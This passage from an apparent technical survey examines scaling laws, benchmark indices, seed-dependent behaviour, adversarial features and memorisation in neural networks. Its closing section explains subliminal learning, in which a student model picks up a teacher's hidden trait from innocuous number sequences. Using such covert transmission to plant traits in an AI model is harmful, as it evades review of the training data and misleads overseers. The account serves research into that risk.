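| Training sequences | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
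| One-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponent for parameters roughly halved from the bigram sequences to real text, although the architecture stayed the same. This is hard to reconcile with a single universal value, unless the conditions Liu and Gore have in mind exclude such shallow models or simple data.

Barkeshli and colleagues also challenge the idea that power laws in the loss must come from power laws in the data. They trained models on sequences generated by random walks on a randomly connected network of 8,192 points, where no statistic follows a power law. The loss still fell as a power of both parameters and data, with exponents of about 1.03 and 0.75, and a power law fitted much better than an exponential curve. So the spectrum and skills explanations can't cover every case, unless the power laws arise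 inside the model during training, which the researchers suggest is possible. The geometric explanation doesn't obviously apply either, since separate tokens don't form a smooth surface.

The same experiments give less evidence about the role of architecture. Models with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens had a parameter exponent of 0.35 on real text, so the usual scaling doesn't require great depth. Models that used μP, a scheme for transferring training settings between widths, had an exponent of about 0.5. That would be a large gain in efficiency, but these models also had a shorter context and smaller batches, so μP may not be the cause. Barkeshli and colleagues call the result preliminary and add that training small models better could change the exponents, because small models are often limited by what they can learn in practice rather than by what they can represent.

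Cagnetta and colleagues have come closest to predicting an exponent in advance, but only the data exponent, and only after training models to measure $\gamma$. A stricter test would be to publish the exponent for a new body of text before anyone trains a series of models on it. Every explanation of the parameter exponent relies on measurements of trained networks, an assumed distribution of skills, or values that were already known. None of them predicts $E$, $A$ and $B$ for a new model family, so engineers still have to fit these to small training runs.

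### From loss to benchmark scores

People usually care about what a model can do, and average loss is an indirect guide to that. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for a few numbers that would summarise scores on many tasks. They collected benchmark results for about 100 public models, treated each model as a point with one coordinate per benchmark, and applied principal component analysis.

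The first component accounted for about 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The first roughly measured general ability, since models with a high value did well on almost everything. The others mainly reflected differences in mathematics and programming. Within each family, the first component rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Some families gained more ability than others from the same computation, but the relation between the components and performance on more difficult tasks was similar across families. Ruan and colleagues could therefore use weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do, including on tasks where the weaker models had barely begun to succeed.

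The share of variance explained by the first component depends strongly on which models are in the sample. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of general ability and a skill specific to that benchmark, and the specific skills are independent with a standard deviation of 1. If general ability has a standard deviation of 2 across the sample, any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, and the first component of eight benchmarks explains 83% of the variance. Among the best models alone, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The correlation then drops to 0.2, and the first component explains 30%. A sample that ranges from tiny models to the largest will therefore make ability look more one-dimensional than a sample of only leading models would.

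### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different tests. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_b(c_m-h_b)}},$$

where $c_m$ is the model's capability, $h_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $s_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer adjusts all these numbers together to fit the available scores. Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

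Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any predictions, so the scale has no natural zero. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. As of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest value, 167, according to Epoch's page on that model. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and $s_b=0.1$, the formula gives 50% for GPT-5 and 85% for GPT-6 Astra.

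The fit produces one number per model whether or not a single common ability exists, so evidence for a common ability has to come from the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. A model could score higher than predicted on one coding benchmark by chance, but if it does so on every coding benchmark and scores lower than predicted on every mathematics benchmark, there is a real difference that the index doesn't capture.

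*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, Epoch, 2025) found a similar pattern in newer models. The largest component was again general capability. The second distinguished models that were good at carrying out long tasks as agents with software tools but weaker at mathematics and vision. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it. A developer's training choices can evidently change a model's abilities in ways that a single index doesn't show.

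The common factor also depends on the choice of benchmarks. If half of them test mathematics, it will give more weight to mathematics. Five similar tests add much less evidence than five different ones, and benchmarks on which every model scores close to 0% or 100% barely distinguish between models. Untested abilities can't affect the index.

Some abilities don't follow the general trend. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. The largest models of the time were generally the least truthful, because they had learned to imitate the misconceptions better, which lowers average loss on human text.

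### Smooth loss and sudden success

A task can also change abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, every step must be right, and errors are independent:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of solving the whole problem |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If we score only final answers, a multi-step ability can seem to appear suddenly even though each step improved gradually. Scoring each step would reveal the progress earlier. But if accuracy on a single step also jumps, the scoring method can't explain the jump. The skills theory allows for such jumps. Under this theory, the loss stays smooth because it averages over thousands of skills that models acquire at different sizes.

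In both cases, small errors in a forecast can become large ones. If the true accuracy per step is 93% and the forecast is 90%, the predicted success rate on the ten-step problem is 35% and the actual rate is 48%. On a fifty-step problem, the predicted rate is 0.5% and the actual rate is 2.7%, more than five times as high.

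## When do the neglected details matter?

Scaling laws predict average loss without tracking individual answers, which is fine if the average is all you care about. But suppose a coarse description of a network predicts its answers wrongly on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. All of these mistakes could fall in one group of inputs. If the group makes up a fraction $q$ of the total, the only guarantee is

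$$\text{error rate within the group}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{q}.$$

With an overall error rate of $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, the error rate could reach 10% in a group that makes up 1% of inputs, or 100% in a group that makes up 0.1%. If conditions change and the affected inputs become 50 times as common, the overall error can grow 50-fold. A low average error also guarantees nothing about the single worst input or about inputs that never occurred before. The first section's criterion for a macro-variable has the same weakness, because mutual information is also an average over inputs. A macro-variable can therefore be adequate for average loss but inadequate for rare inputs, changed conditions or worst cases.

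### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the first section's example, the only prediction was $\theta_1+\theta_2$, so the difference $\theta_1-\theta_2$ was perfectly sloppy. Suppose $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights on two cues that always agree in the training data. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so it corrects their sum and leaves their difference at its random starting value. If the cues later point in opposite directions, the prediction becomes $\theta_1-\theta_2$, so the difference is now stiff. Two training runs with identical test scores could then give different answers under the new conditions.

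D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on strongly altered versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual settings.

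| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

With 50,000 pixelated images, independent random errors would produce a spread of less than 0.2 points, so the differences between seeds are real. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly predicted its accuracy on altered ones. A larger model with much more pretraining was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy still varied by 1.9 points on the altered-contrast images.

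On unaltered images, average accuracy is an excellent macro-variable, although it doesn't show which images a particular run gets wrong. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points, but when he split the test images into two halves, the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. A run's errors on different images were nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% another, and 21.8% got both right, almost exactly the product of the two. Averaging over 10,000 images therefore removes most of the randomness, and the true accuracy varies by only about 0.03 points between runs. Jordan notes that it varies more when the test data come from a different distribution than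 the training data.

The same thing happens in language models that process speech. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one model six times from the same starting weights, using a different random seed each time. The seed affected little more than the order of the examples and which neurons were temporarily switched off during training. On recordings like those used in training, the six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the familiar recordings did worst. Doubling the training set and making it more varied reduced the effect of the seed but didn't remove it. More data of the same kind may not help, since going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech increased the variation between seeds on the main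 fairness measure.

The seed can also determine whether a language model has an ability at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports tasks on which some seeds succeed and others fail, with few in between. As models grow, the *probability* of success can rise smoothly even though performance seems to jump in any one series of models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Pythia models with ten seeds per size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. The others learned abruptly, when several attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens) settled into the right pattern. Copying those patterns into an earlier checkpoint gave it most of the ability.

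All ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, so for this task the seed matters only over a limited range of sizes. Coarse descriptions can also hold across seeds when the details differ. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that the smallest Pythia models, trained from different seeds, got better at working out the meaning of ambiguous words along similar curves, though their most important attention heads were in different layers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) likewise reports very similar large-scale structure across four seeds.

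### Variance is not importance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether a network relies mainly on the leading principal components of its activations. They trained a small network to report two unrelated features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was the parity of four others. Both were yes-or-no outputs that the network learned perfectly, so they mattered equally to its task.

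Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. When they kept only the top two principal components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components.

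A tenfold difference in variance means that the two values of the easy feature are about 3.2 times as far apart as those of the hard feature. The output layer can compensate with weights 3.2 times as large for the hard feature. So even if three components hold 95% of a layer's variance, you would still need to show that later layers don't amplify the remaining 5% before concluding that the network's computation is three-dimensional. Sparse autoencoders have a similar bias, because their training also penalises squared error and so favours features with high variance.

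The bias also affects comparisons between networks. Some networks trained only on hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that separately trained networks might appear to converge because easy features dominate their representations, though they say the convergence could also reflect real constraints on learning.

This objection doesn't rule out low-dimensional descriptions, but principal components may be the wrong way to find them. The network has only two outputs, so at most two directions in its last hidden layer can affect its answers. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction for each feature by comparing activations with and without it. Moving activations along a feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature without changing its other answers. This required knowing in advance which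 features to look for, which is much harder in a language model.

Part of the bias comes from the order of learning, since training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a parity in several ways, which spread its variance over different directions. But some image networks gave the most variance to shape, the hardest feature to learn, so researchers can't correct for the bias by assuming that low-variance features are the complex ones.

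### Patterns too small to see

A feature can be highly predictive and still be invisible to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a trained network assign them to another class. They then labelled each photograph with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered photographs correctly more often than chance. In one version of the experiment, as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes, relying on the visible features would have given wrong answers on the original task, so the network must have learned from the tiny alterations.

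Many weak signals can add up to a strong one. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values. Suppose each is on average 0.05 standard deviations higher than normal in pictures of cats and 0.05 lower in pictures of dogs, with independent noise. Guessing the animal from a single value is right 52% of the time, while guessing from the sum of all 3,072 is right 99.7% of the time. But an adversary can reverse nearly all the answers by shifting every value a tenth of a standard deviation toward the other animal's average. Ilyas and colleagues call features like this non-robust.

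The sum is a single number, so a network that relies on it still has a simple description. *Coarse* can mean having few variables or being visible at a large scale, and these are different properties. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes evidence that the smallest changes that fool a network on different images lie largely in a few shared directions. This supports low-dimensional theories, but not the idea that the few variables will match what people see.

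Non-robust features don't explain every such failure. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes changes to an input that exploit real patterns in the data from those that exploit flaws in one particular set of weights. A theory of the data could in principle predict the first kind, but predicting the second may require knowing the weights.

### Rare cases

Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when rare groups of examples make up enough of the data, a learner has to memorise individual labels to get close to the best possible accuracy. Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples in ten classes, and 20% of the data come from 10,000 rare groups, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000. About 3,700 of these groups will appear exactly once. If a group's label can't be predicted from the other groups, the network can learn it only from that single example.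 A network that guessed the labels of these 3,700 groups instead would lose about 6.6 percentage points of accuracy.

A network often has to memorise many useless labels along with the useful ones because it can't tell them apart. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) explains that a rare example that will help later can be statistically indistinguishable from a mislabelled one. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) makes a similar point about groups so rare that the learner could safely ignore them if it could identify them.

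This is compatible with a simple law for average accuracy. Each memorised label adds only 0.002 percentage points, so the average can be predicted from the number of labels the network has stored and depends hardly at all on which ones. Predicting the answers for all 3,700 groups takes about 12,000 bits, because each label must be specified separately. A compressed version of the network could therefore score almost as well overall but fail badly on some groups. Feldman uses the theory to explain why compression affects some subgroups more than others. The theorem depends on its assumptions, however, and a network needs to memorise less if it can work out the labels of rare cases from features they share with common ones.

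Language models show a related difference between common and rare cases. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of small Pythia models in *PolyPythias*. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with five different seeds at each size in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. Average loss fell throughout, but the models' predictions became more alike while they learned overall word frequencies, then moved apart between about steps 256 and 2,000 as they began to use context.

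By the end of training, the models agreed well on frequent tokens but differed more on rare ones than they had before training. This is not very surprising, because untrained models all give nearly uniform predictions. Larger models converged again faster in the last phase of training, so scale may reduce these differences. But the largest had only 410 million parameters, so the study doesn't show whether much larger models would agree on rare tokens.

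### Hidden transmission

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case in which both the visible content of the data and the average loss leave out what matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. They instructed a "teacher" language model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" on those numbers, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes acquired the obsession and answered questions in the style of "Purrfect!". Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning, and it depends on the teacher and student sharing an initialisation.

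A model with two weights shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose its output on numbers is $\theta_1+\theta_2$ and its fondness for cats is $\theta_1$. Raising the teacher's $\theta_1$ by 1 raises both by 1. A student that starts with the teacher's original weights and connections, and is trained only to match the teacher's output on numbers, raises each weight by 0.5, so its fondness for cats rises by 0.5. If the student's fondness for cats depended on a third weight instead, it could match the numbers just as well without becoming fonder of cats.

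In a real network, gradients play the part of these connections, and they depend on the current weights. Let the student start at $\theta_0$ and the teacher be at $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\delta$ is small. On any input $x$, their outputs differ by about $\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\Delta\theta=\eta\,(\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta)\,\nabla f(x)$, so

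$$\delta\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\big(\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta\big)^2\;\ge\;0.$$

Whatever the example is about, the step never moves the student away from the teacher along $\delta$, and usually moves it closer. This tends to transfer the trait but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its gradients are different and the square no longer appears, so the same examples could strengthen the trait, weaken it or leave it unchanged. In the cat experiment, an instruction changes the teacher's activations and not its weights, so the argument applies only approximately, to the extent that a small weight change would have the same effect.

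It isn't clear how general subliminal learning is. Researchers have found it in several models, including GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, but the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a low-rank fine-tuning method.

Some coarse structure may exist even here. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that transmitted traits form clusters, so training a student on data from a teacher with one trait can also strengthen related traits. Similar traits at first grew stronger together in the student and only later separated, much as the linear networks discussed earlier learned what animals have in common before learning to tell a canary from a salmon.
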